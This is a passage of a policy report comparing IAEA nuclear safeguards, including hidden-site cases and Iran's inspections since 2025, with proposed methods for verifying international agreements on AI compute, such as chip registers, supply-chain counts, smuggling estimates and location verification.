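The next step is complementary access, the right to visit places outside the routine inspections. Inspectors normally give at least 24 hours' notice. If they are already at a nuclear site and want to see another building there, they can give two hours' notice, or less in exceptional cases. They may look around, measure radiation and take samples. The state can shield commercial or security secrets, for example by covering equipment, as long as inspectors can still do their job.

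The IAEA's right of access is limited. The agency is not allowed to check the new declarations "mechanistically or systematically", and if it finds an inconsistency, it must usually let the state explain before demanding access. It can ask to take environmental samples at a location the state has not declared. If the state cannot provide access there, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency in another way, for instance by letting it sample nearby.

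Environmental sampling makes the 24 hours' notice matter less, because uranium particles are very hard to remove. Inspectors wipe surfaces with small cotton cloths and seal the cloths in bags. In a clean laboratory, technicians find particles about a thousandth of a millimetre across and measure their isotopes, which show whether the uranium has been enriched and how far. In 2003, Iran delayed inspectors' access to a workshop called Kalaye Electric and renovated the building in the meantime, but samples still revealed enriched uranium that did not match Iran's declarations. But the protocol allows inspectors to sample air or water across a whole region only after the IAEA's board approves the method and the procedures.

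The agency also uses information it can get without access to sites. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, describes the agency's Open Source Information System, a database that searches the web for keywords about nuclear technology and collects news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts. New items arrive twice a day with automatic tags for country and facility. Analysts who each cover a set of countries then confirm or discard them, which takes them between five minutes and an hour a day. The IAEA also buys commercial satellite images, and governments may pass it intelligence. The method depends on checking whether information from these outside sources agrees with what the state reports and what inspectors see.

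### The broader conclusion

For states with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol, the IAEA tries to reach what it calls the broader conclusion, that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities". The ordinary conclusion covers only *declared* material, so the broader one also requires the IAEA to judge whether the state's declarations are complete.

To conclude that all of a state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) must find no sign that the state has diverted declared material or misused a declared facility, and no sign of undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country. Analysts compare the state's declarations with one another and with outside information, send inspectors to look into discrepancies, and check whether the evidence as a whole is consistent with the country's industry.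 The first evaluation can take years, and the IAEA reviews its conclusion annually.

The newest Safeguards Statement covers 2025. The EU (2026) told the IAEA's board in June that the agency had drawn the broader conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating 63 others with an Additional Protocol in force. Sada El-Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, an Egyptian news report on the Safeguards Statement, gives the rest of the breakdown.

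| States with comprehensive agreements, 2025 | Number | What the IAEA concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol, evaluation complete | 75 | All nuclear material stayed in peaceful use |
| Additional Protocol, evaluation continuing | 63 | Declared material stayed in peaceful use |
| No Additional Protocol | 32 | Declared material stayed in peaceful use |
| Outdated agreement for states with little or no nuclear activity | 11 | None |

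These groups account for 181 of the 182 states with comprehensive agreements, and the statement deals with Iran separately. Nearly three decades after the board approved the protocol, the IAEA vouches for the completeness of declarations in 75 of the 182, or about 41%, the same number as for 2024. A state can lose the broader conclusion without doing anything wrong. Ukraine again did not receive it for 2025 because the war prevents inspectors from verifying some of its declared material.

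"No sign of undeclared activity" is evidence of absence only if the search would probably have found something. Inspecting only declared sites lowered the verifier's suspicion of a hidden site from 20% to 19.7%. If a wider search would expose half of all hidden sites, and an honest state would pass it 99 times in 100, a clean result would lower the 20% estimate to about 11%. If the search would expose nine in ten, the estimate would fall to about 2.5%. The IAEA attaches no such percentage to its broader conclusion, so governments have to judge for themselves how much to rely on it.

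Governments have always had to judge how much doubt to accept when verifying a treaty. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete nuclear test ban, while the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political decisions and did not come from seismology. The treaty the two countries signed later that year left out underground tests, which would have needed inspections.

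### Who found the hidden sites

Four well-known cases since the Additional Protocol's approval show how undeclared nuclear work has actually come to light.

| Case | Who exposed it | By what means | How long after work began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz, Iran (enrichment plant) | An Iranian exile group, August 2002 | Press conference citing sources inside Iran; satellite images then confirmed the site | 1 to 2 years after construction began |
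| Fordow, Iran (enrichment plant) | American, British and French leaders, September 2009 | Intelligence sources and satellite images of tunnelling | About 3 years after the main construction began |
| Al Kibar, Syria (reactor) | Israeli intelligence, 2007 | Photographs from inside the building | About 6 years after construction began |
| Libya (centrifuge programme) | American and British intelligence, then Libya itself, 2003 | Penetration of a smuggling network and seizure of a cargo | About 8 years after Libya revived the programme |

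The National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exile group, revealed Iran's centrifuge plant at Natanz, and IAEA inspectors visited in February 2003. Western intelligence agencies may well have known about the site earlier. Under the rules then in force for Iran, a state did not have to give the IAEA a new plant's design until 180 days before nuclear material arrived, so Iran could argue that it was not yet late in declaring Natanz. It had no such defence for the undeclared uranium it had already imported and used in experiments. The centrifuge programme began in 1985, and the IAEA had missed it for 17 years.

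Iran told the IAEA about its Fordow enrichment plant in a letter of 21 September 2009, four days before Western leaders announced it. The usual explanation is that Iran had learned that they knew about the plant. Fordow lies inside a mountain and was meant to hold about 3,000 centrifuges, too few to fuel a power station but enough to make material for about one bomb a year. The IAEA later found signs in satellite images that digging might have started as early as 2002, about seven years before Iran's letter.

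Satellites had photographed the building at Al Kibar well before 2007, but it looked like a plain box in the desert. Analysts recognised it as a reactor only with the help of ground-level photographs, which Israeli agents reportedly copied from a Syrian official's computer. Israel bombed it in September 2007. By the time the United States briefed the IAEA in April 2008, Syria had cleared the ruins and put up another building. Inspectors who visited in June still found particles of processed uranium, and in 2011 the agency concluded that the destroyed building was very likely a reactor.

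Libya bought its centrifuge equipment from the network of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who sold nuclear technology to several countries. American and British intelligence had penetrated the network, and in October 2003 they had a ship carrying centrifuge parts diverted and searched. Libya, already in secret talks with both governments, gave up the programme in December. IAEA inspectors verified what Libya handed over, but they had not known about the programme beforehand.

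In all four cases, somebody else made the discovery and the IAEA confirmed the details afterwards. Baker agrees that the older system, based on INFCIRC/153 alone, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared facilities, but he counts no known major failure where a comprehensive agreement was combined with an Additional Protocol. The four cases are consistent with his count. Syria and Libya had no protocol in force, and neither did Iran when the exile group exposed Natanz. Iran applied one voluntarily from December 2003 but stopped in February 2006, the year the main work at Fordow began.

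This clean record is weaker evidence than it seems, because states with something to hide tend to stay out of the protocol or leave it. Inspectors therefore mostly use the strongest system to check states that were unlikely to cheat. Baker also counts at most a few known attempts at serious violations across all the kinds of nuclear treaty he studied. If a system had caught three attempts out of three, its detection probability could still be as low as 37%, since a system with that probability would catch all three about one time in twenty (0.37^3 ≈ 0.05). The count also leaves out any attempts that nobody has discovered.

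### Iran since the strikes of June 2025

The IAEA has since lost much of its ability to check even what Iran has declared. The first large loss came in February 2021, when Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, which it had resumed under the 2015 nuclear deal. Iran also closed its centrifuge workshops to inspectors, and the IAEA has not known how many centrifuges Iran has since then. Inspectors still visited the enrichment plants almost daily.

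Those visits ended on 13 June 2025, when Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites. The United States joined nine days later. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a report to the agency's board dated 4 June, records that Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation, agreed in Cairo in September 2025 to procedures for resuming inspections, and declared that agreement terminated in November. A second American and Israeli campaign began on 28 February 2026. As of that report, inspectors had recently seen only one of Iran's declared facilities, the Bushehr nuclear power plant, and could give no information on the size, composition or whereabouts of the enriched uranium.

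The IAEA estimates that, just before the first strikes, the stock included 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60%. Weapons typically use uranium enriched to about 90%. At 60%, the 440.9 kilograms contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or between 10 and 11 significant quantities. This is consistent with the "as many as 10" bombs that the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, mentioned in an interview quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* (2025). Inspectors are supposed to verify such material every month, according to JNS's *IAEA 'can't provide any information' on Tehran's enriched uranium*. By 13 November 2026, when the IAEA sent its members a new confidential report, they had not done so for 17 months. The agency told its members that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material, according to The Times of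 Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* (2026).

Inspectors use seals, cameras and regular visits to keep their inventory of nuclear material up to date. After a long gap they lose what they call continuity of knowledge and have to find and measure everything again, and some of the old figures were only estimates. A verifier who lost track of a country's AI chips for a year would have a similar job.

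Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, but inspectors still do not know exactly where it is or whether it holds nuclear material, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). They had planned to visit on 13 June, the day the bombing started. In February 2026 the agency saw on satellite images that vehicles were regularly using the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. When the agency asked for access, Iran replied that the site had come under illegal attack and did not let inspectors in. Without a visit, the agency could not determine what the activity at the tunnel was.

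Iran says it cannot return to normal inspections under threat of attack. It has also accused the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for their strikes. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026) notes that military action has followed IAEA findings twice in 18 months. Iran's accusation may be self-serving, but other governments will have noticed the sequence. A state asked to tell a rival where all its large AI clusters are could reasonably worry that the rival would use the locations to choose targets.

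### Comparing uranium with chips

How much of this experience applies to compute depends on physical differences between the two technologies.

| Feature | Nuclear material | AI chips | Easier to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Often powder, gas or liquid, which inspectors measure with some error | Separate objects that inspectors can count | Chips |
| Producers | Mines and plants in many countries | Very few makers of the most advanced chips | Chips |
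| Traces | Particles that last for years | None from computing itself | Nuclear |
| Civilian use | A specialised industry | Data centres serving the whole economy | Nuclear |
| Location of the user | At the plant | Possibly in another country | Nuclear |
| Product | Material that someone must store and move | A file that anyone who has it can copy | Nuclear |
| Time needed for misuse | Weeks to a year or more | Possibly much less | Nuclear |

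The case for the analogy rests mainly on the first two rows. Measurement error at a plutonium plant can hide 80 kilograms of material, but counting chips involves no comparable error. Chips also have a much narrower supply chain. Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, considers computing supply chains much easier to monitor than nuclear ones. He points out that there is only one TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most leading AI chips, and one ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print their finest patterns, whereas at least nine countries have nuclear weapons.

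Governments and companies would probably object to inspections of AI hardware on grounds such as the risk to secrets, the cost and the lack of precedent, but Baker finds that nuclear negotiators overcame comparable objections. Nearly all states disclose where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other the locations of nuclear weapon bases. The strongest inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones. Baker therefore recommends starting with a limited system for AI that governments could expand quickly if they later wanted more.

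His optimism depends on preparation, above all on developing ways to inspect chips without exposing what they compute. It also applies mainly to chips that inspectors can reach. He writes that nuclear inspectors looking for secret facilities rely on voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies as well as their own limited information, and he gives no reason to think an AI inspectorate could avoid the same dependence.

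Krawec takes a more practical approach and looks for an AI counterpart to each of 24 IAEA tools. She discusses three in detail. She rates a public database modelled on the Open Source Information System as highly feasible, because independent researchers could build it without anyone's permission. She gives voluntary reporting by AI companies a medium rating. She gives a low rating to itemised hardware inventories for data centres, similar to the lists of material that nuclear plants submit, because no organisation has the authority to demand them.

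These ratings measure how easily someone could set up each tool. Ranking the tools by how useful they are for finding undeclared compute might nearly reverse the order. A company with a secret cluster won't report it voluntarily. News items and published research mostly reveal projects that nobody is trying to hide, although Krawec would also collect shipping data on computer hardware, which could expose a mismatch. Inventories would become very useful if a verifier could compare them with an independent count of chips from the factory.

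Inspectors may not recognise a violation even when they see one. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe ask how easily an outsider can distinguish a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how closely the technology is integrated with the rest of the economy and the armed forces. Inspectors have to look closely if the uses look alike, and if the technology is highly integrated, a close look exposes a great deal that has nothing to do with the agreement. Daley, who applies these ideas to AI, uses their examples of missile silos and biotechnology. Silos are large, fixed and comparatively easy to identify from a distance. Biotechnology is at the other extreme, since the same fermenter could make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, in a plant full of commercial secrets.

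Daley places frontier compute between the two. Thousands of advanced chips need an installation with power and cooling, but the same cluster might run commercial products, permitted research and military programmes. As a result, he expects a vicious circle in which fear of spying leads states to restrict access, the restrictions leave doubts about compliance, and opponents of the agreement use those doubts to demand even more intrusive inspections.

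If an agreement requires parties to declare every cluster above a certain size, an undeclared one is a violation whatever it is computing. Inspectors then only have to establish that a building holds enough AI chips to exceed that size, which is much easier than working out whether the chips are training a forbidden model. The Additional Protocol similarly requires states to declare their centrifuge factories, including those that hold no uranium. The drawback for AI is that thousands of ordinary businesses might have to report to a security regime.

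The analogy is weakest after a violation has taken place. In 2019 and 2020, IAEA inspectors found uranium particles at places in Iran that the agency has linked to a secret programme from the early 2000s and before, even though Iran had tried to clean the sites. A computing cluster gives off heat while it runs, but once the chips are gone, it leaves no residue that a laboratory could use to determine which model somebody trained there or when. Inspectors might still find records, witnesses or the model itself, but they would have nothing like the swipe samples that exposed Kalaye Electric.

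Discovering a secret cluster late is also less useful than discovering hidden plutonium late, because inspectors can still remove the plutonium or at least guard it. Once training has finished, the project may already have copied the model to another country, and seizing the chips will not bring it back. Daley writes that finding a prohibited run at that stage "provides information, not a warning". Remote access also makes it harder to identify who is responsible. A nuclear inspector who finds a secret plant usually knows which government to blame, but the people behind a training run may never have set foot in the country where the chips are.

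The IAEA has treated eight kilograms of plutonium as a significant quantity for decades, whereas the amount of compute that inspectors would need to find keeps shrinking. The world's AI chips now contain about 2,000 lots of 10,000 H100-equivalents, far fewer than the more than 200,000 significant quantities of nuclear material under IAEA safeguards. If the target fell to 40 chips, the same stock would contain half a million lots. Brundage thinks that keeping track of the world's ten largest data centres may be quite feasible, but that following the top hundred would be much harder, and the top thousand harder still.

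Brundage also worries about breakout time, the interval between a decision to cheat and a finished weapon. Negotiators designed the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran to keep this at about a year, long enough for governments to respond. He thinks some dangerous changes to an AI system could conceivably take hours or even seconds, though he stresses that nobody knows and that the most dangerous activities may take months. A large training run is one of the slow activities, but it is still fast compared with the delays at Natanz, Fordow, Al Kibar and in Libya, which ranged from one to eight years.

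Delays in detecting secret nuclear plants were survivable largely because the plants take years to build and then need more time to produce enough material for a weapon. The world learned of Natanz, Fordow and Al Kibar before any of them had started full operation. If a covert AI project builds its own data centre, a verifier has a similar but shorter opportunity to find it, between the first deliveries of equipment and the end of training. A project that takes over existing machines skips the construction, so a verifier has to find it during the months of the training run.

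## Counting chips from the factory onward

Any covert project needs chips, and somebody has to make them. If a verifier knows how many AI chips exist and where most of them are, subtraction gives the number that are missing, even when nobody has any idea where to look for them:

unaccounted chips = chips produced − chips scrapped or lost − chips found at declared sites

Nuclear inspectors do similar bookkeeping for plutonium one plant at a time, whereas a chip balance has to cover the whole world.

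Subtracting the chips scrapped and found from the chips made gives an upper limit on hidden compute rather than an estimate, because a missing chip may simply be on a lorry, in a warehouse, or in the server room of a business that nobody has asked. The limit is also sensitive to error, since a small percentage error in a large total can exceed the number of chips missing. Suppose factories have made 20.2 million H100-equivalents, owners have scrapped 100,000 and inspectors have found 20 million, which leaves 100,000 unaccounted for. If the production figure could be wrong by 2%, or about 400,000 (enough for four clusters of 100,000), the true number missing could be anything from zero to 500,000. To exclude a single hidden cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents, a reasonable first target under a long halt, the production figure would have to be right to within 0.05%.

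### The paper trail

The count usually starts at TSMC, which prints many copies of a chip design on each silicon wafer and tests them, so it knows how many good copies, called dies, it has made. Packaging then joins the die to stacks of fast memory. An H100 has one main die and five memory stacks, and its successor, the H200, has six stacks, according to IFP, an American think tank. Only three companies make this memory, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out, so a verifier can use their sales as a separate count. If they shipped 500,000 stacks for H100s, there should be about 100,000 H100s, and a chip designer that reported 80,000 would have to account for the other 20,000.

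Even at this stage it is easy to count the wrong thing. Nvidia's chief executive said the company had shipped 6 million Blackwell GPUs, the generation after the H100, by October 2025. He was counting dies, and each Blackwell chip contains two, so Epoch AI reads the figure as 3 million chips.

Chips become harder to track after packaging. Nvidia sells many of its chips to companies such as Foxconn, Dell and Supermicro, which build them into servers and resell them. It records the revenue when the first buyer takes delivery, and that buyer is often an assembler rather than the company that will run the chips. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia estimates who its final customers are from purchase orders, product specifications and internal sales data, so even the manufacturer is partly inferring where its chips went after the first sale.

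A server may then pass through distributors, cross a border with a customs declaration, and wait weeks or months for a rack and a power connection. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, an Epoch essay, estimates that the industry had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which only 16 million were running if installation took one quarter. A verifier who compared factory output with running machines would find 4 million missing, probably almost all for innocent reasons.

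Data-centre chips last roughly three to six years. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* does not subtract retired chips from its totals, which makes little difference while the stock is growing so fast. Retirements would matter more to a verifier, because a party could report working chips as scrapped. If owners reported scrapping 3% of a stock of 20.2 million H100-equivalents in a year, about 600,000 would leave the count with no evidence beyond the owners' reports. Inspectors would need to see the scrapped chips or watch someone destroy them.

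| Step | Record | What the record can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Wafers started, dies that passed testing | Good dies listed as failures; the real customer |
| Packaging | Finished chips, memory stacks used | Memory that went into other products |
| Server assembly | Invoices, serial numbers | The final buyer |
| Resale and export | Contracts, customs declarations | Front companies, mislabelled cargo |
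| Installation | Asset lists, site inspections | Chips that move after the inspection |
| Scrapping | Disposal certificates | Working chips that an owner has written off |

### Why follow chips and not buildings

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) makes the most detailed case for starting from the chips. Scher later led the draft treaty with the ban at 10^24 FLOP. Scher and Thiergart consider an adversary state willing to spend billions of dollars on AI and perhaps billions more on defeating the inspectors. They give three reasons why tracking chips would be more reliable than detecting secret data centres.

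A state with undeclared chips might not need a large building to use them. It could divide 100,000 H100s among 20 sites and train across all of them. Each site would have 5,000 chips and draw about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes. Around 500 data centres worldwide already have a capacity above 10 megawatts. Scher and Thiergart expect that a state could hide each of the 20 sites if it had the chips.

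They also argue that chips are closer to what an agreement would restrict. More than 80% of data-centre electricity goes to work other than AI. Inspectors who visited every data centre above 5 megawatts would have to check hundreds or thousands of buildings. Most would contain no AI chips, and some run classified government networks.

Finally, the supply chain is narrow. Fewer than 20 plants fabricate the most advanced chips, so inspectors could cover all of them.

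The argument from small sites depends on how well training works when the chips are far apart. Scher and Thiergart say they have only a cursory understanding of that research, but reason that a state would willingly accept a penalty of, say, 30%. They concede that looking for buildings may work if only sites above 50,000 chips matter. The supply-chain argument is the most convincing of the three, but it applies to chips that haven't been made yet and does little for the millions that left the factory before anyone kept a register. Scher and Thiergart accept that finding those could be quite difficult, and recommend watching data centres as well.

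### Who owns the existing stock

The nearest thing to a public chip balance is the ownership database described in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Koopmanschap and Barten use it to divide up the world's stock of chips.

| Owner, end of 2025 | H100-equivalents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Named companies | 15.7 million | 78% |
| Chinese customers | 1.12 million | 5.5% |
| Others | 3.36 million | 17% |
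| Total | 20.2 million | |

Koopmanschap and Barten call these "chips", but Epoch's matching figures measure computing capacity. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* converts chips by their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million. An inspector would need the number of devices to check a register and their capacity to apply a compute threshold.

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70% of the total. Google alone has about 5 million H100-equivalents, most of them its own TPU chips. Epoch worked out who owns these chips mainly from financial data. No one has counted Microsoft's chips on site, for example, so Epoch relies on analysts' estimate that Microsoft accounts for about 21% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, which fits what Microsoft spends on equipment.

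Koopmanschap and Barten report that a separate Epoch survey has identified the facilities that house 15% of the stock, or about 3 million H100-equivalents. Under a strict chip balance, the other 17 million count as unaccounted for. Nearly all of those are presumably in the ordinary data centres of companies that could disclose their locations if a law required it. The database also lists rented machines under their owners, so OpenAI, which rents nearly everything it trains on, hardly appears.

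Some of the 3.36 million listed under "others" also have known or likely owners. Epoch thinks neoclouds, smaller companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, may own most of the Nvidia share. Some belong to national AI projects in countries such as Canada and France. Tesla has disclosed that it had 120,000 H100-equivalents for training in September 2025. A register would account for many of these, and the verifier could then focus on the rest.

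Epoch works from public accounts and press reports, and its corrections suggest what errors to expect. In April, Epoch AI (2026) found that it had not subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "other" category, which had inflated the total by about a million H100-equivalents. The 20.2 million total matches Epoch's separate sales total of about 20 million, so it probably includes the correction. If it doesn't, the "other" category falls to about 2.4 million.

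A month earlier, Epoch AI (2026) had cut its estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million after taking account of Amazon's own disclosures. Epoch's model of Nvidia's sales to October 2025 also differs from the figures Nvidia's chief executive gave. The model estimates 2.54 million Blackwell chips, compared with his 3 million, and 4.3 million of the older Hopper chips, compared with his 4 million. If a Blackwell counts as 2.5 H100s, the model's total is about 850,000 H100-equivalents lower than his, although he gave round figures.

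Each of these discrepancies is larger than a 2% error, which would be 400,000. Epoch also leaves out some hardware, such as gaming chips and the hundreds of thousands of AI chips that Meta has designed for its own use. A verifier with access to factory records could do far better, but no verifier has that access yet.

The totals are also old. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, the December 2025 total of 20.2 million would have grown to roughly 60 million by 24 November 2026, the date of Epoch AI's last sales data update according to its *AI chips*. The 60 million is a projection, not an Epoch figure. A 2% error would then be 1.2 million.

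### What smuggling has shown

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and smugglers have evaded the restrictions for much of that time. Their success is the best evidence of how well existing records track chips that someone is trying to hide.

The chip balance has already revealed one large discrepancy. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but when Nvidia catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which takes both figures from press reports, counts the other 50,000 as about 111,000 H100-equivalents. They may have gone to China, but some could have been in storage or on their way to a site, and Epoch allows that none may have reached China. The discrepancy is a reason to investigate Megaspeed, but it doesn't establish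 where the GPUs went.

C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, has since examined who owns Megaspeed and found a network of owners who may have ties to China. C4ADS also used Chinese procurement records to identify 56 restricted Nvidia chips that universities and research institutes bought between July 2025 and January 2026, for $1.7 million in total. It found 50 shipments in trade data, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India or Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. At the price the universities and institutes paid, about $30,000 a chip, those shipments would hold about 440 chips. C4ADS does not estimate a total and says its findings almost certainly understate the trade.

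Studies that do estimate a total arrive at figures hundreds of times larger.

| Study | Period | Method | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | Simulation of two smuggling routes | 140,000 chips (10,000 to several hundred thousand) |
| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | Extension of the CNAS figure | 452,000 H100-equivalents (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | Known diversions combined with a model of the resale market | 660,000 H100-equivalents (290,000 to 1.6 million) |

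*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), models two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy small batches of chips from resellers in third countries and re-export them. In the other, smugglers set up a genuine cloud company, buy large volumes from server makers and send part of them on. CNAS based its assumptions about the number and size of these operations on news reports and Chinese online marketplaces, where its researchers found 132 listings for restricted chips. CNAS stresses that its estimate is extrapolated from known cases and is not a total of confirmed ones.

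Epoch estimates the amount of smuggled compute from both the supply side and the demand side. On the supply side, it lists alleged diversions that add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Half of that comes from one American indictment, which accuses Supermicro employees of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion, though it explicitly states only that $510 million worth reached China. Epoch discounts the cases for false or exaggerated allegations, then scales them up to account for undetected smuggling.

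The scaling affects the estimate far more than the discount does. If the genuine cases came to 150,000 H100-equivalents, the implied total would be 1.5 million at a detection rate of 10%, 600,000 at 25%, and about 190,000 at 80%. Epoch's median estimate of the detection rate is 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Epoch's main text gives a range of 10% to 80%, but a footnote gives the upper end as 60%. There is no good way to measure this rate, because that would require knowing how many cases went undetected.

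On the demand side, Epoch multiplies the number of sellers in China by the volume each handles, a method taken largely from CNAS. This gives a median of 700,000, against 530,000 from the supply side. The agreement is encouraging but not very strong evidence, because both calculations use some of the same cases. Epoch averages the two, which narrows the range to between 290,000 and 1.6 million. That would be reasonable if their errors were independent, but if press coverage has biased both estimates in the same direction, the range should be wider.

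The ChinaTalk estimate, which Epoch cites for comparison, starts from the CNAS figure for 2024, so the three estimates in the table are not independent. By all three estimates, though, many chips went somewhere their sellers had no permission to send them. At Epoch's median, smuggled chips make up about 3% of the world's stock and roughly a third of China's. A single cluster of all 660,000 H100-equivalents could repeat the largest training runs of 2025 in about three weeks. But the evidence suggests that the chips are spread among many buyers. One Chinese vendor spoke of companies ordering 200 or 300 at a time.

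Inspections have not been a reliable safeguard. In December 2024 The Information reported that Nvidia had asked Supermicro and Dell to spot-check customers in South-East Asia. Some of Supermicro's customers had copied the serial numbers from servers they had bought and attached them to other machines. An inspector who compared labels with a list would have found nothing wrong. Searching a register for duplicate serial numbers wouldn't necessarily help, because a duplicate shows up only if both machines are in the register, and the one that has gone to China is not.

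### Chips made in China

Inspectors could in principle audit the supply chain that smuggled chips come from, starting at the beginning, but China's own chips come from a different supply chain. Epoch's median estimate for official Nvidia sales to China is 400,000 H100-equivalents, so roughly 700,000 of the 1.12 million in the Chinese category must come from other makers, mainly Huawei. In 2025 Huawei overtook Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power in China, at least on paper.

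Epoch takes Huawei's volumes from outside analysts, assumes that Huawei sold everything it made, and doesn't try to identify the buyers. For most of its chip estimates, the 90% range runs from about two-thirds of the median to 1.5 times the median. If the same holds for Huawei, the range around 700,000 is about 470,000 to just over a million. The difference is enough for more than 50 clusters of 10,000.

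ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives a broader total of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range from 1.8 to 4.8 million. The total includes smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese companies rent from abroad, which Epoch's Chinese category leaves out. The range is too wide for a verifier to use the total to test a Chinese declaration.

Better statistics would help less with Chinese chips than with others. For an Nvidia chip, the records of fabrication, memory and sale belong to companies in different countries, and anyone falsifying the count would have to corrupt several of them. A chip that China designs, makes and installs at home may leave records only in China, where the government could alter them all. Records from a foundry abroad can also mislead, because the foundry knows how many dies it has produced but may not know whom they are really for.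 CNAS notes that American officials were investigating TSMC over its part in making chips for Huawei.

An agreement that covered China would therefore need inspectors inside Chinese chip plants. China would presumably demand the same in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States.

### Tracking new chips

Counting future chips depends mostly on whether inspectors are allowed to do it. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a system in which inspectors follow every new AI chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to a monitored site. Parties would refuse transfers outside the system, and any plant that inspectors could not track would have to stop production. They think this would be technically sufficient today and would remain so for smaller clusters, because inspectors track each chip individually. In the worst case, governments could stop production altogether, since few plants are involved.

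This is probably right about secret factories, at least for now, because a plant that depends on ASML's machines is much harder to hide than a cluster. Their view is more optimistic about transport and resale, where the known smuggling has happened. Scher and Thiergart add that a very advanced AI might find new ways to make chips without the existing supply chain.

A register would have to track each chip after it leaves the factory. Scher and Thiergart's version would require owners to tell a central regulator what chips they have and where, and to update the entry after every sale. They think governments could set this up in less than a year. CNAS suggests starting more modestly, with the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the American export-control agency, requiring notice of every export, re-export and change of ownership for controlled chips.

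Inspectors would not have to look at every chip to test such a register. If a share f of the listed chips is missing, a random check of m entries finds at least one gap with probability

1 − (1 − f)^m

If 10,000 chips are missing from a register of a million, the missing fraction f is 1%, and a check of 300 entries has a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. If 10,000 are missing from a register of 20 million, the same chance requires checking about 6,000 entries. That is still manageable, but the sample would include only about three missing chips. If one entry in a thousand had a clerical mistake, the check would also find about six innocent errors, and inspectors would have to investigate all nine cases. Random checks also test only the chips on the register, so they would miss any chip that was never registered.

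With location verification, some of the evidence would come from the chip itself. A trusted server sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs its reply with a private key, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, so if the round trip takes t seconds, the chip is at most c × t / 2 away, where c is about 300,000 kilometres per second. If a server in Singapore received a reply within 2 milliseconds, the chip would have to be within 300 kilometres, a range that includes southern Malaysia but no part of China. A slow reply would not establish where the chip is, since congestion can delay the signal from a nearby chip.

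The method can show that a particular key is near a server, but this shows that the chip is there too only if nobody has extracted the key. The H100 has such a key, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand a determined state. They expect chips with good enough security to take at least two years to develop, then more than a year to become a large part of the stock.

CNAS is less worried about this because it wants to catch smugglers. It proposes software that would let owners outside the United States prove periodically that their chips are not in China, as a condition of the export licence. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had developed optional software of this kind. The weakness of the key may not matter much for catching smugglers, because when a chip stops replying, the authorities know which device to ask about and who sold it. Some chips, though,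 will stop replying because they have broken down.

Members of Congress have proposed making location checks compulsory. The Chip Security Act, as Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, would require export-controlled chips to include a means of location verification within 180 days of the law taking effect, and would require exporters to report signs of diversion. A separate Senate bill of April 2025 would pay whistleblowers who report smuggling. CNAS supports such rewards and has called for raising the BIS budget from $191 million to $313 million. It estimates that smugglers made more than twice the bureau's yearly enforcement budget from three reported cases.

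None of these measures would do much to verify American restraint. They cover chips that leave the United States or reach unauthorized users abroad, but five American companies own most of the world's stock, and an export law doesn't require them to disclose where their domestic chips are. A Chinese government that wanted proof of a pause by OpenAI would need a register that covered chips in the United States as well as abroad.

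### Gathering in the old ones

Verifiers have no manufacturing record they can trust for chips that already exist. Scher and colleagues propose that governments find these chips by every available means, including sales records, compulsory reporting, intelligence, electricity data, short-notice inspections and tips from whistleblowers, and gather them into monitored facilities. The treaty's 16-chip limit would determine which owners had to take part.

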